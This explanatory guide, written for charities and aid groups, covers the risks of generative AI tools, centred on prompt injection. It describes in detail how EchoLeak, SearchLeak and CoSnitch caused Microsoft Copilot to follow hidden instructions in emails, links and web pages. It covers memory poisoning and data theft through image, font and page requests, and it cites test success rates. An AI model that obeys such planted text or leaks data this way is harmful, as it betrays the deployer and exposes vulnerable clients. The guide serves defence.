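# Weaknesses of generative AI tools that civil society organisations should understand before relying on them

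## What AI tools do civil society organisations use, and who could be harmed when they fail?

Generative AI tools produce text, images or other material in response to requests in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot are the best-known examples. Civil society organisations, which include charities, aid agencies, campaign groups and community associations, use these tools to draft funding applications, translate letters, search files and answer the public. Some organisations now also let the tools carry out tasks in mailboxes and databases.

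The tools are cheap and often good at the job, but they fail in ways that ordinary office software does not. They can fluently state a false rule, show a file to the wrong person, or carry out an instruction an outsider hid in a document. How much harm this does depends mostly on what the tool can read, what it is allowed to do, and whose details are in the files.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

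Most of these tools use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that produces an answer by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word.

When someone types a question into a chatbot on a charity's website, the software sends the model a longer text called the context, which contains everything the model receives for that answer. The context usually starts with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the visitor never sees. Either the developer or the deployer writes it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the tool in its own work, while the provider supplies the tool. A charity's system prompt might restrict the chatbot to questions about appointments and opening hours. The earlier messages in the conversation come next, followed by the new question.

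The model calculates how likely each possible piece of text is to come next, given all of that. The software picks one of the likely pieces and adds it to the end, and the model calculates again on the longer text. After a few hundred rounds, the letter is complete. Many current models first write out working that the user may not see, but they produce it in the same way.

Retrieval, connectors and agents make a language model more useful and more dangerous. With retrieval, the software searches a store of documents and adds the passages it finds to the context before the model answers. A connector lets the tool read from or act on another service, such as a mailbox, a calendar or a shared drive. An agent is a tool that carries out a task in several steps by using other software, with limited human involvement. At each step, the model's output can include a request for an action, such as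 opening a message or searching a folder. Other software performs the action, and the result goes back into the context for the next round of prediction.

Several weaknesses follow from this design. The prediction step doesn't check the answer against facts, so a model can invent a court ruling by the same process that it uses to cite a real one. The context is also a single run of text, with no strict separation between the deployer's instructions and a stranger's email. This makes prompt injection possible, an attack in which the model follows text in its context as an instruction, against the wishes of the user or deployer. Unless an organisation runs the model on its own machines, the whole context is also sent to someone else's computers.

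### Four uses, and what each can reach

The example from here on is an invented refugee legal-aid charity. It has twelve staff, no security specialist and a changing group of volunteers who interpret, draft letters and answer the phone. Its shared inbox receives messages from clients, government offices, landlords and strangers. Its case files, kept on a shared drive, contain witness statements, medical reports, home addresses and the names of relatives who are still in the country the client fled. A chatbot on its website answers common questions in several languages.

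This invented charity uses AI in four ways, and most real organisations will recognise at least two of them.

| Use | What the tool can read | What the tool can do | At the invented charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on a personal account | Whatever the person types, pastes or uploads | Write an answer | A volunteer pastes in a client's statement to translate it |
| Assistant inside office software | Usually the email, files and calendar that the staff member can open | Search, summarise and draft; in some products, send or edit | A caseworker asks for a summary of everything about one client |
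| Chatbot for the public | Its system prompt, the documents the charity supplies, visitors' questions | Answer strangers in the charity's name | A man asks late at night how long he has to appeal |
| Agent that acts | Whatever its connectors open, often including incoming mail and web pages | Send messages, change records, fill in forms | An agent sorts the shared inbox and books appointments |

Different people bear the harm in each case. When the volunteer pastes in a statement, the client's story leaves the charity without the client's knowledge. If the office assistant retrieves a misfiled document, a colleague or volunteer may read things about a client or another colleague that they should not have seen. The man could lose his appeal because of a wrong answer from the public chatbot. The agent can send a confidential letter to the wrong address before anyone at the charity has looked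 at it.

The personal account has the least power of the four, and managers are the least likely to know about it. But consumer chatbots now offer connectors too, so a volunteer who links a private account to the charity's mailbox gives it almost as much access as an office assistant, without the charity having decided to allow it.

### How far use has outrun control

Two surveys give the broadest picture of AI use among aid workers. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy, which runs training for the aid sector, carried them out with Data Friendly Space, an NGO that builds data tools for the sector and owns an AI platform. The first, *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025), surveyed 2,539 people from 144 countries and territories. Of these, 93% had used AI tools and 70% used them daily or weekly, but only 22% worked for an organisation with a formal AI policy.

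The follow-up in January 2026 drew 1,729 responses. According to the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026), 95.3% of respondents had used AI for work and 75% did so daily or weekly. Only 23.3% reported that their organisation had a formal AI policy, while 16% said one was in preparation and 45% said there was none. At least 40% of all respondents had therefore used AI for work in an organisation that, as far as they knew, had no policy on it. Local organisations had the most daily users but the lowest share of staff reporting a policy, at 13%, compared with 31% at international NGOs and 39% at UN agencies.

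Respondents chose whether to take part and reported on themselves. The partners acknowledge that they distributed the 2025 survey through their own networks, notably to users of an online learning platform, and that this probably attracted people with better digital skills and more positive views of technology than the average aid worker. The figures for use are therefore probably too high for the whole workforce. The bias in the policy figures is harder to guess. Some respondents may work under a policy they have never seen, although in practice that is much the same as having none. The rise in policies of 1.5 percentage points from 2025 to 2026 could be due to chance alone, given the sample sizes.

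Confidence did rise, with the share of respondents who thought AI had made their work more efficient up 17.7 points to 64.6%. Yet only 3% called themselves experts, and about a third had received training from their organisation. Such confidence with so little expertise or training is concerning, even allowing for who answers such surveys.

The 2026 survey also found that 29.8% were using AI agents, but the term has been used for different kinds of tools. The briefing note describes agents as technology that takes actions on behalf of users. The accompanying announcement, the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *75% of humanitarians now use AI regularly* (2026), refers to custom agents, such as those built on Microsoft Copilot Studio or OpenAI's programming interface. Some Copilot Studio bots only answer questions from a folder of documents. In the glossary of the 2025 report, "commercial AI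 agents" meant ChatGPT and similar tools. Some aid workers have surely let a program act in their accounts, but this figure doesn't show how many.

British charities show a similar gap. The Charity Digital Skills Report 2026 drew 807 responses, 71% of them from small charities (those with incomes up to £1 million). *Trust issues rise as charities' AI adoption continues* (Civil Society, 2026) reports that 79% of the charities routinely use AI, 44% take no action to manage its risks, and 36% of the small ones have an AI policy. If the same charities answered the questions on use and risk, at least 23% use AI routinely and do nothing about its risks. A third of boards have "poor" AI skills. These respondents also volunteered, answering open invitations such as *How is your charity really finding digital and AI right now?* (Amar, 2026), which was addressed to charities of any size. The British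 figures describe charities, whereas the humanitarian ones describe individuals, so comparing 79% with 95% does not show which group is more enthusiastic about AI.

The British respondents seem to have noticed the problem. The share who named lack of trust in AI tools as an issue rose from 15% to 35% in a year, while use also rose.

ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, cites the same British report's finding that 51% of charities lack a formal AI policy, and adds that staff often use the tools informally, without guidance. When staff use AI tools without the organisation's approval or knowledge, it is usually called shadow AI. A missing policy does not prove shadow AI, because the director of a small charity may know what everybody uses. But it does mean that no one has told the volunteer at the invented charity whether she may put a client's statement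 into a personal chatbot, and she will probably have to decide quickly, while the client waits.

### Why the same mistake costs more in this sector

Two breaches in 2026 show what is at stake when information about vulnerable people gets out. No one has reported either as a failure of an AI tool, but AI tools increasingly read the same kinds of record.

On 14 May 2026 intruders broke into the application that people in Gaza use to register for food and cash from the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency. Goldberg and Loy, reporting for The New Humanitarian, quote WFP's confirmation of the unauthorised access and put the number of affected households at about 600,000. WFP told aid recipients 17 days after the attack that the breach exposed names, ID and mobile numbers, and location data, which included neighbourhoods according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. An anonymous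 whistleblower told the reporters that an outside expert had warned WFP about weaknesses in the application two days before the breach and that headquarters had called the matter resolved. WFP said it could not answer questions about the timeline beyond the date of the attack.

The people in that database had little choice about being there. *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked* (2026), a statement by the digital rights group Access Now and other critics of WFP, says applicants had to supply their dates of birth, marital status, family members' names and ID numbers, health conditions such as pregnancy or disability, and where they were sheltering. WFP says the intruders reached considerably less than that. The statement calls the choice "consent or go hungry", and it is hard to disagree. Someone who needs food, or a lawyer before a deportation hearing, generally cannot go elsewhere if they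 distrust an organisation's data practices, so almost all the responsibility for caution falls on the organisation.

Both governments and private opponents may want the data. No party has claimed the WFP attack, but the breach came while Israel was requiring aid organisations to hand over personal information about their staff as a condition of working in the West Bank and Gaza, a requirement that its Supreme Court upheld on 20 May. Governments can have strong reasons to want such lists, and some can demand them. Among private opponents, a violent ex-husband may be looking for the address of a shelter, a trafficker for a witness, or a company for the sources of a campaign group that has embarrassed it. For the invented charity, the most dangerous reader of a case file may be the government of the country the client fled, because the client's parents still live there.

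Few organisations have anyone whose job is to keep such readers out. TechTarget's *How agentic AI threat intelligence aids NGO cyber defense* is a case study of a commercial monitoring product used by Protect.ngo, a Geneva nonprofit that gives free security help to nearly 700 member organisations. The article reports that Protect.ngo has recorded more than 2,000 attacks on NGOs and quarantined more than 560,000 phishing emails (forged messages that try to trick people into giving up passwords or money). The count of attacks was 1,100 in March 2025, around the time Protect.ngo adopted the product, so part of the increase may reflect better detection. Large organisations can have the same staffing problem. Goldberg and Loy cite a 2022 audit which found that WFP's Palestine operation had not assessed or reduced the risks of collecting personal data because it lacked the technical capacity.

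The other breach began at Beacon, a supplier that sells British charities a database for managing contacts and donations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Healthcare and Victim Support Charities Affected by Beacon Cyber Incident* (2026) reports that it has around 1,500 customers. Beacon (2026) told customers that the probable cause was a compromised access key to its Amazon Web Services storage, which code files on the public web may have exposed. The malicious activity on 27 July lasted about an hour and a half, and Beacon believes the attacker exported the entire database, including attachments. Beacon had encrypted the stored data, but this did not protect it because the attacker held valid credentials, so Amazon's systems would have decrypted the files during the export.

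The attack's effect on each charity depended on what the charity had stored in Beacon. Victim Support, which helps victims of crime, said its Beacon system held donation and supporter information but no case records. LawCare, which supports lawyers, used Beacon to manage information about its callers as well, so the attacker may have the details of any lawyer who had contacted it, the Law Gazette reported.

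In its guidance, Beacon (2026) also reminded customers that each charity is the "controller" of the data it stores, so under British data protection law each had to judge whether it was required to notify the regulator and the people affected. A charity that gives client records to an AI supplier should expect to make much the same judgement if the supplier suffers a breach.

### Attacks that merely use AI

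In November 2026 attackers hit several American fundraising platforms at once, and headlines attributed the attacks to AI. The donor-management service DonorPerfect took its software offline for 11,000 customers, according to *Nonprofit fundraising platforms like GoFundMe Pro, DonorPerfect are under attack* (Lake, 2026). The claim that AI was involved rests largely on statements by Lauren Sheehan, president of the company that owns DonorPerfect. She told The NonProfit Times, in *Multiple Fundraising Platforms Targeted By Bots* (2026), that there was "a lot of evidence" of AI bots and that the attackers had come in through the company's marketing website. In Infobae's *GoFundMe confirmó que un atacante accedió a datos personales de donantes* (2026), a later account that draws on her interview with Fortune, she only suspects that AI bots were involved.

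GoFundMe Pro, GoFundMe's platform for nonprofits, also disclosed a breach that month. An intruder obtained donors' names, addresses and phone numbers through the platform's programming interface during two periods in October and November, according to IBTimes UK's *GoFundMe Confirms Data Breach Exposing Donors' Private Information* (2026). GoFundMe has not said how many people the breach affected.

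Even if Sheehan is right that AI bots did the work, this would not be a weakness of any AI tool that a charity had chosen to use. A useful test is whether the same thing could have happened to an organisation that had never used AI. Here it could, because a donor database is exposed to bots whether or not the fundraiser drafts her letters with ChatGPT, and the remedies are ordinary security measures. By contrast, when a chatbot invents a deadline or an assistant follows an instruction hidden in an email, the organisation's own tool causes the harm, and an up-to-date firewall may not prevent it.

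The two kinds of problem sometimes overlap. Infobae reports that the GoFundMe intruder also accessed credentials for the link between GoFundMe Pro and Salesforce, a customer database that many nonprofits use, and could have opened their records there. AI connectors commonly depend on stored credentials too, so each new connector adds credentials that could be stolen. Stolen names and addresses also make forged messages more convincing. Such a message to the invented charity's shared inbox is ordinary phishing if only people read it, but if an AI assistant also reads the inbox, the sender can write instructions for the assistant.

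## How can text in an email or web page take over an AI assistant?

When an AI assistant reads an email, the email's text enters the model's context alongside the deployer's instructions and the user's question. If the email contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the most likely continuation of the combined text may be an answer that carries it out, even though a stranger wrote it.

This kind of attack is called prompt injection. The attacker only needs to put text where the assistant will read it, without breaking into anything or knowing a password. If the assistant reads a mailbox, anyone who knows the address can do this.

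### Why there is no complete fix

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. As Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he named it after SQL injection, an attack in which someone types part of a database command into a web form and a badly built website runs it. In both attacks, a computer treats information from an outsider as a command.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection misleads people. In December 2025 it published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. In David C's words, "there is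 only ever 'next token'", a token being a word or part of a word. Developers can mark an email as untrusted, train the model to give it less weight, or filter out suspicious text. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but none rules it out.

These attacks are hard to prevent partly because staff often want the assistant to act on an email. For example, a client emails a charity asking it to use her new address, and a caseworker tells the assistant to deal with it. A malicious request can look exactly the same. To tell the two apart, the software would need information about who is entitled to ask for what, and the wording of the email doesn't establish that.

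David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has more access than the person making a request and wrongly uses that access on their behalf, like a clerk with keys to the file room who fetches a file for anyone with an official-looking note. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C argues that nobody can fully repair this one, so an organisation should assume that an injection will sometimes succeed and ask what the attacker could then do. He recommends that a model have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. If the remaining risk is too high, he says, the task may not suit a language model.

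David C's claim that a complete fix may never come is a tentative forecast. But an organisation choosing a tool now can base its decision on the weaker claim that current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data, which is much harder to dispute. Developers can also make systems safer without fixing the model. David C points to work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, who put limits into the ordinary software around it. A charity that buys a finished assistant can't do this itself and depends on the supplier.

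Prompt injection is direct when the attacker's text reaches the model as though it were the user's own request, and indirect when the text sits in an email, file or web page that the tool reads on the user's behalf. David C's example of indirect injection is a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. Willison complains that many people now use "prompt injection" to mean tricking a chatbot into an embarrassing answer. That is closer to a jailbreak, in which the user attacks the model's safety rules, whereas the user is usually the victim of an indirect injection.

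### EchoLeak: theft by email

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams. Researchers at the security startup Aim Security found it in January 2025, built a working demonstration and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack and shows which defence failed at each stage.

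The attack begins with an ordinary-looking email that has no attachment or malware. The text reads like a business request to the recipient, but the attacker wrote it for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Microsoft had installed a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to catch injection attempts. The classifier missed the polite request, though it would have flagged a crude order to ignore previous instructions.

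The email has no effect until the employee asks Copilot a question, perhaps days later. Copilot then searches for relevant material and finds the attacker's email, which enters the same context as the organisation's internal documents, with no defence keeping the two apart. Reddy and Gujral class this as a failure of least privilege, the principle that a person or program should have only the access its task requires.

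The email's instructions lead Copilot to pick out the most sensitive details in the context and write them into a web address in its answer. Anyone who runs a website can see the full address of every request it receives, so the address can reveal a password or a client's name to them. Copilot's software was supposed to remove links to outside sites before the user saw the answer, but the filter recognised only the most common way of writing a link, so the researchers used another.

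The employee would have had to click an ordinary link, so the researchers used an image, which a browser requests automatically when the answer appears. Microsoft also allowed the page to load content only from a list of approved sites. The attacker's site was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch any address passed to it. The browser therefore sent its request to Teams, which contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the private data.

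Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after it was reported, and customers did not need to install anything. The details became public on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

Fortune (2025) called EchoLeak the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from an AI product in live use. Willison's list of earlier cases, which includes ChatGPT in April 2023, Google Bard in November 2023 and Slack in August 2024, casts doubt on that second claim. Researchers had been demonstrating such thefts for two years, and EchoLeak was also a demonstration. EchoLeak differed in that the employee didn't have to click anything, but they still had to ask the assistant a question that brought up the attacker's email. Someone who uses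 the assistant every day will probably do so eventually, especially if the email covers subjects that staff often ask about.

### Two Copilot flaws from 2026

A year later Varonis, a company that sells data-security software, published two more attacks on Microsoft assistants. Both could start with a single click on a link to a genuine Microsoft site.

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a weakness that affected organisations using Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. A link to Copilot's search page can include a search query, which Copilot treated as an instruction. An attacker could therefore write a long instruction into a link, send the link to an employee, and have Copilot search the employee's mail and files as soon as the page opened. This is closer to direct injection than EchoLeak was, because the attacker's words arrive where the employee would have typed.

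The rest of SearchLeak resembles EchoLeak. Copilot's answer again contained an image whose address carried the stolen data. Microsoft's software converted such images into harmless text only once the answer was complete, but the browser requested the image while the answer was still appearing. The list of approved sites failed for nearly the same reason as before. It included Microsoft's search engine, Bing, whose image-search feature fetches pictures from any address. Microsoft had closed the route through Teams, but Bing provided another a year later.

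Taler's published example extracts only the subject line of one email, but subject lines sometimes contain security codes. Varonis's research director told Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, that the attack could extend to everything the user can open. This is plausible because Copilot searches with the user's own permissions, but the published example doesn't demonstrate it.

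The other flaw, which Varonis named CoSnitch, affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the researchers found it by asking Copilot why a link could not run an instruction automatically, then asking follow-up questions until one of its explanations included the name of an undocumented setting that made this possible. A link with that setting ran its instruction as soon as the victim opened it, and the instruction kept running even if the victim closed the tab at once. In one test, Copilot retrieved the full text of an email containing a password from a connected Gmail account. The attacker did not need an image to get the data out, because Copilot can open web pages to summarise them and the attacker could make it open an address containing the data.

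CoSnitch also had a part that needed no special link, in which a web page could write lasting instructions into Copilot's memory.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | CoSnitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise | Copilot Personal |
| What the victim did | Asked a question that brought up the attacker's email | Clicked a link | Clicked a link, or asked for a summary of the attacker's web page |
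| How data left | Image request through Teams | Image request through Bing | Copilot's own page-opening feature |
| Report to full fix | January to May 2025 | No published report date; fix in June 2026 | December 2025 to 18 August 2026 |
| Severity score out of 10 | Not compared here | 6.5 (Microsoft), 7.5 (US national database) | 8.8 |

CoSnitch took about eight months to fix. Kantra (2026), in *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data*, calls the August release the "final fix", which suggests that Microsoft had fixed part of the flaw earlier. Varonis said it had seen no evidence of real attacks. Taler's account of SearchLeak doesn't say when Varonis alerted Microsoft, so it is unclear how long that fix took. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* dates it to June 2026. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot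 Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) explains that Microsoft made the change on its own systems, so customers could not have followed TechRadar's advice to "patch now". Customers can't speed up this kind of repair, and until it comes they can only limit what the assistant can reach.

The severity ratings are confusing. Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical but gave it only 6.5 on CVSS, the industry's ten-point scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) attributes Microsoft's lower score to the need for a click. TechRadar reported a score of 10. CoSnitch also required the victim to act, yet it scored 8.8. Notebookcheck calls that critical, although on CVSS only scores of 9 and above are critical. A small organisation will learn little about its own risk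 from these scores and would do better to ask which files the assistant could open while the flaw existed.

An organisation also has to work out whether a warning applies to the product it uses. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) and Fame Systems' *CoSnitch* (2026) both describe the August flaw as one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace product. Varonis, which found the flaw, says it was in Copilot Personal, and Blake (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data on a Single Link*, also thinks it was limited to that version. Even if an organisation pays only for the workplace product, a volunteer who had connected a private Copilot account to a work mailbox would have been exposed to CoSnitch, and a manager checking the organisation's subscriptions would not have known.

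Suppliers other than Microsoft also have this problem. Ars Technica reported on 20 August 2026 that a similar attack could extract chats and other personal data from xAI's assistant, Grok, and that it still worked although xAI had known about it since June.

### When the instructions stay

Many assistants now have a memory feature that saves short notes about the user, such as a preferred language or job title, and adds them to the context of later conversations. If an attacker plants a note, the prompt injection therefore repeats every time the user opens a new chat.

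In the CoSnitch demonstration, the researchers published a web page containing an ordinary article and instructions in text too small and pale for a person to see. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot read the whole page, saved the attacker's note to memory, and returned a normal summary. The note remained after a password change, a sign-out and a move to a new device, because it was stored with the account and didn't depend on how the user logged in. United Nations University advises that the only reliable way to clear such notes is to review and reset Copilot's memory settings by hand.

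The workplace version had a similar weakness. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes it, and the blog's author, a security researcher, also presented it at a hacker conference in Singapore. One of his test documents looked like a biography of Albert Einstein but contained a hidden instruction. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot gave one and asked whether it was helpful. Answering either "yes" or "no" triggered the instruction, which saved a note to Copilot's memory. After that, whenever the user pasted a password into any conversation, Copilot displayed a small page that loaded a font from the researcher's server, with the password in the font's address.

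In October 2025 he reported the route for getting data out, and Microsoft finished closing it in March 2026. Microsoft reported the memory part as fixed in December. Fonts had worked for getting data out because Microsoft restricted font sources less tightly than image sources.

A planted note can do damage even if it isn't used to steal anything. Varonis showed that such a note could make Copilot describe a serious security flaw as harmless. In a legal-aid office, a false note that a certain type of appeal has no deadline could distort the assistant's answers for months. A caseworker who suspected an intruder would probably change her password, but that wouldn't remove the note.

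### The lethal trifecta

Data theft becomes possible when an assistant combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and defines untrusted content as any text or image that an attacker could control. All the thefts described so far relied on all three conditions.

The theft fails if any one of them is missing. An assistant that can read only published leaflets has nothing worth stealing. If it reads confidential files but never sees anything an outsider wrote, the attacker cannot give it instructions. An assistant that cannot send data out may still follow instructions in a malicious email and copy a client's address into its answer, but the answer goes only to the caseworker who asked.

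The way out is the hardest of these to recognise, because it can be something that people don't think of as sending data. Willison counts any web request, including loading an image or showing a link for the user to click. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) discusses an agent that could email the user's own inbox without asking for approval. These emails could leak data even though they went only to the user, because they could contain images from outside websites. When the user opened such an email, the email program requested the images from web addresses that contained the stolen data.

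Even so, suppliers concentrate on blocking the routes by which an attacker can get data out. Embrace The Red argues that this is the only part of the attack they can realistically control in Microsoft 365 Copilot, because an office assistant is of little use unless it reads private files and incoming mail. Willison says that suppliers fixed almost all the earlier cases promptly, usually by blocking the route out. In the Copilot cases, however, the repairs with known dates took between four and eight months, and researchers kept finding another route, first through Teams, then through fonts and Bing.

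Staff can also leak data themselves, which no supplier can prevent. If the assistant drafts a reply to a stranger that includes details from a client's file, a busy caseworker may send it without reading to the end.

Breaking up the trifecta prevents this kind of theft, but not every kind of harm. The applicant with the doctored CV wants a favourable assessment, not data, and he needs only a tool that reads his CV and a recruiter who trusts the result. A landlord could also hide a sentence in a letter that makes an assistant leave the date of an eviction hearing out of its summary, even if the assistant has no internet connection. If the tool can also take actions, an injected instruction might make it delete a record or cancel an appointment.

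### A stranger writes to the invented charity

Suppose the invented refugee legal-aid charity has given its AI assistant access to the shared inbox and the case files. On Monday a message arrives from someone who claims to work for a letting agency. It asks about a client's tenancy in three polite sentences. A paragraph below them is addressed to the assistant and written in white letters on a white background. The caseworker sees only the three sentences and leaves the message for later.

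On Thursday she asks the assistant to summarise the client's housing situation. Its search finds the client's witness statement, a list of relatives abroad and the stranger's message, which matches because it mentions the client's street. The white paragraph and the relatives' names are now in the same context. If the assistant follows the white paragraph's instructions, and the software lets the answer load an image or open an outside address, the names could reach the stranger within seconds. How often such an attack works depends on the model and the product's defences. The charity can't prevent the attempt, because its inbox must accept messages from people it doesn't know.

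Disconnecting the case files would protect the witness statement and the list of relatives, but the shared inbox alone would still provide both private data and untrusted content, because clients also write to it, often with documents attached. The charity could instead use the assistant only on case files, but these contain letters from landlords, employers and government offices, any of which could include hidden text. An attacker would then have to send something that a member of staff saves to the file. That is harder than sending an email, but only slightly harder for a landlord who is already in a dispute with the client.

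Following David C's rule, the charity could limit a tool that sorts new mail to reading one incoming message at a time, with no access to older messages or files, and attaching a label such as "housing" or "urgent". The charity would then be giving the tool little more than it would give the stranger. At worst, the white paragraph could cause a wrong label. A wrong label could still matter if it moved a message about a detained client to the bottom of the pile, so someone would have to check the non-urgent messages too.

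### Why there is often nothing to see

The caseworker would have little chance of noticing the theft. In EchoLeak, the visible trace looked like a broken image or link, and the attacker's email included an instruction not to mention the email in the answer. With SearchLeak, Taler says, the victim might briefly see Copilot working and then get an odd response. In the CoSnitch memory attack, the user asked for a summary and received a good one.

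The usual advice about suspicious messages doesn't help much. The EchoLeak email had no link or attachment. The SearchLeak and CoSnitch links did lead to Microsoft, so a volunteer who checked the site's name, as her training probably taught her to, would have found nothing wrong. Taler recommends looking for Microsoft links with unusually long, encoded endings, but few people will do this reliably, and many harmless links look the same.

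Some signs of a takeover are easier to recognise. An assistant that searches a mailbox unasked, or opens a web page nobody mentioned, may be following someone else's instructions. Microsoft 365 Copilot showed the words "Memory updated" in small type under the user's message when it saved a note, which is a warning sign if the user only asked for a summary. A lasting change in the assistant's behaviour is another clue. In one of Embrace The Red's demonstrations, Copilot began answering English questions in Mandarin, though a real attacker would choose a less conspicuous change.

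Technical records may not reveal an attack either. Varonis says the web request that carried the data out in CoSnitch looked like any other page that Copilot opens. According to Microsoft's documentation, as Embrace The Red quoted it in April 2026, changes to Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory are not recorded in the audit log, which an administrator would check after an incident. This affects how reassuring it is to hear that nobody has exploited a flaw. Microsoft runs the servers and can search its own records, so its statement about EchoLeak carries some weight. Varonis could report only what it had seen of CoSnitch, and the attack left very little for an outsider to see.

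## How often do such attacks succeed, and how well do built-in defences hold?

Nobody knows how often prompt injection succeeds against charities or any other organisations. Most of the available percentages come from laboratory tests in which someone repeatedly attacks a model. These tests report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves their aim. They can show how well a particular model resisted a particular attacker, but not how likely a charity is to face such an attacker.

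Flaws that researchers demonstrate in finished products, such as EchoLeak, show that attacks are possible in software people use, but provide very little evidence of how often they happen. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes how Johann Rehberger, the researcher behind Embrace The Red, set out to publish one flaw a day in August 2025. By mid-month he had covered ten AI products and tools, including ChatGPT, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. All ten were vulnerable, but we can't tell from this whether any criminals had found the flaws.

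Attacks that investigators find in use show that someone is trying, and the number found is a minimum count of attempts. Unless there is a known victim, they don't show that any attempt worked.

### What the latest tests found

In the best recent test results, very few attacks succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, reports that Astra withstood indirect injection in 99.79% of queries on average, an attack success rate of 0.21%. The attacks came from GPT-Red, a program that OpenAI built to find weaknesses automatically. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a success rate of 3.77% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and warns that such rates are not the probability of a real breach.

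OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra. This is a sensible way to make a model more resistant to attack, but it makes the test resemble the training, so an attacker who uses different methods might succeed more than 0.21% of the time.

Anthropic reports even better results for its browser agent, which reads and clicks through web pages for the user. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. It is too early to call the problem solved, because if those scenarios were a random sample of similar ones, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The same article reports that in a more general test by Gray Swan, a security company that specialises in attacking AI models, attackers got through in 2.0% of cases within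 15 attempts, an improvement on 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

Two older sets of results give more detail about attempts and safeguards (the extra protections a supplier puts around a model). VentureBeat, a technology news site, summarised Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, including one of the model operating a computer through its screen. Anthropic published results for Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an attacker that adapted its approach and had 100 attempts at each test environment.

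| Model and task | Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, agent reading outside text | Average per query | Unclear | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5, browser, 129 scenarios | Unclear | Unclear | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 15 | Unclear | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | Off | 0% | VentureBeat |
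| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 200 | Off | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 200 | On | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment; rate is the share of all attacks | Off | 8.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment; rate is the share of all attacks | On (improved version) | 1.4% | Anthropic |

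These figures measure how often a model follows an attacker's instructions, and none of them is for Microsoft 365 Copilot or any other office assistant as a charity would buy it. Whether following those instructions leads to data theft depends on the product around the model. In EchoLeak, for example, the data got out because of how Microsoft's software handled links and images. A charity often can't tell which model its office assistant is running, so it may not be getting the protection described in a new model's system card.

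The suppliers ran or commissioned much of this testing themselves. A public competition provides a partial check. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results, and its co-authors include staff of the British and American government institutes that test AI, but also of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In the competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). Because these people were competing to break the models, the result is a poor guide to an ordinary week at a charity, but it is a good reason not to treat any model as immune.

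### Why these rates don't make a league table

In the table, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 have success rates of 0%, 17.8%, 57.1% and 78.6%. A leaderboard page, Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, reports a rate of 10.7% for the same model on a test called LivePI. The results differ in the task, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards are on, and any of these can matter more than the choice of model.

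The unit used to measure success also varies. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeeds once in each scenario. A company could accurately report a success rate of 1% by counting attempts, or 100% by counting scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

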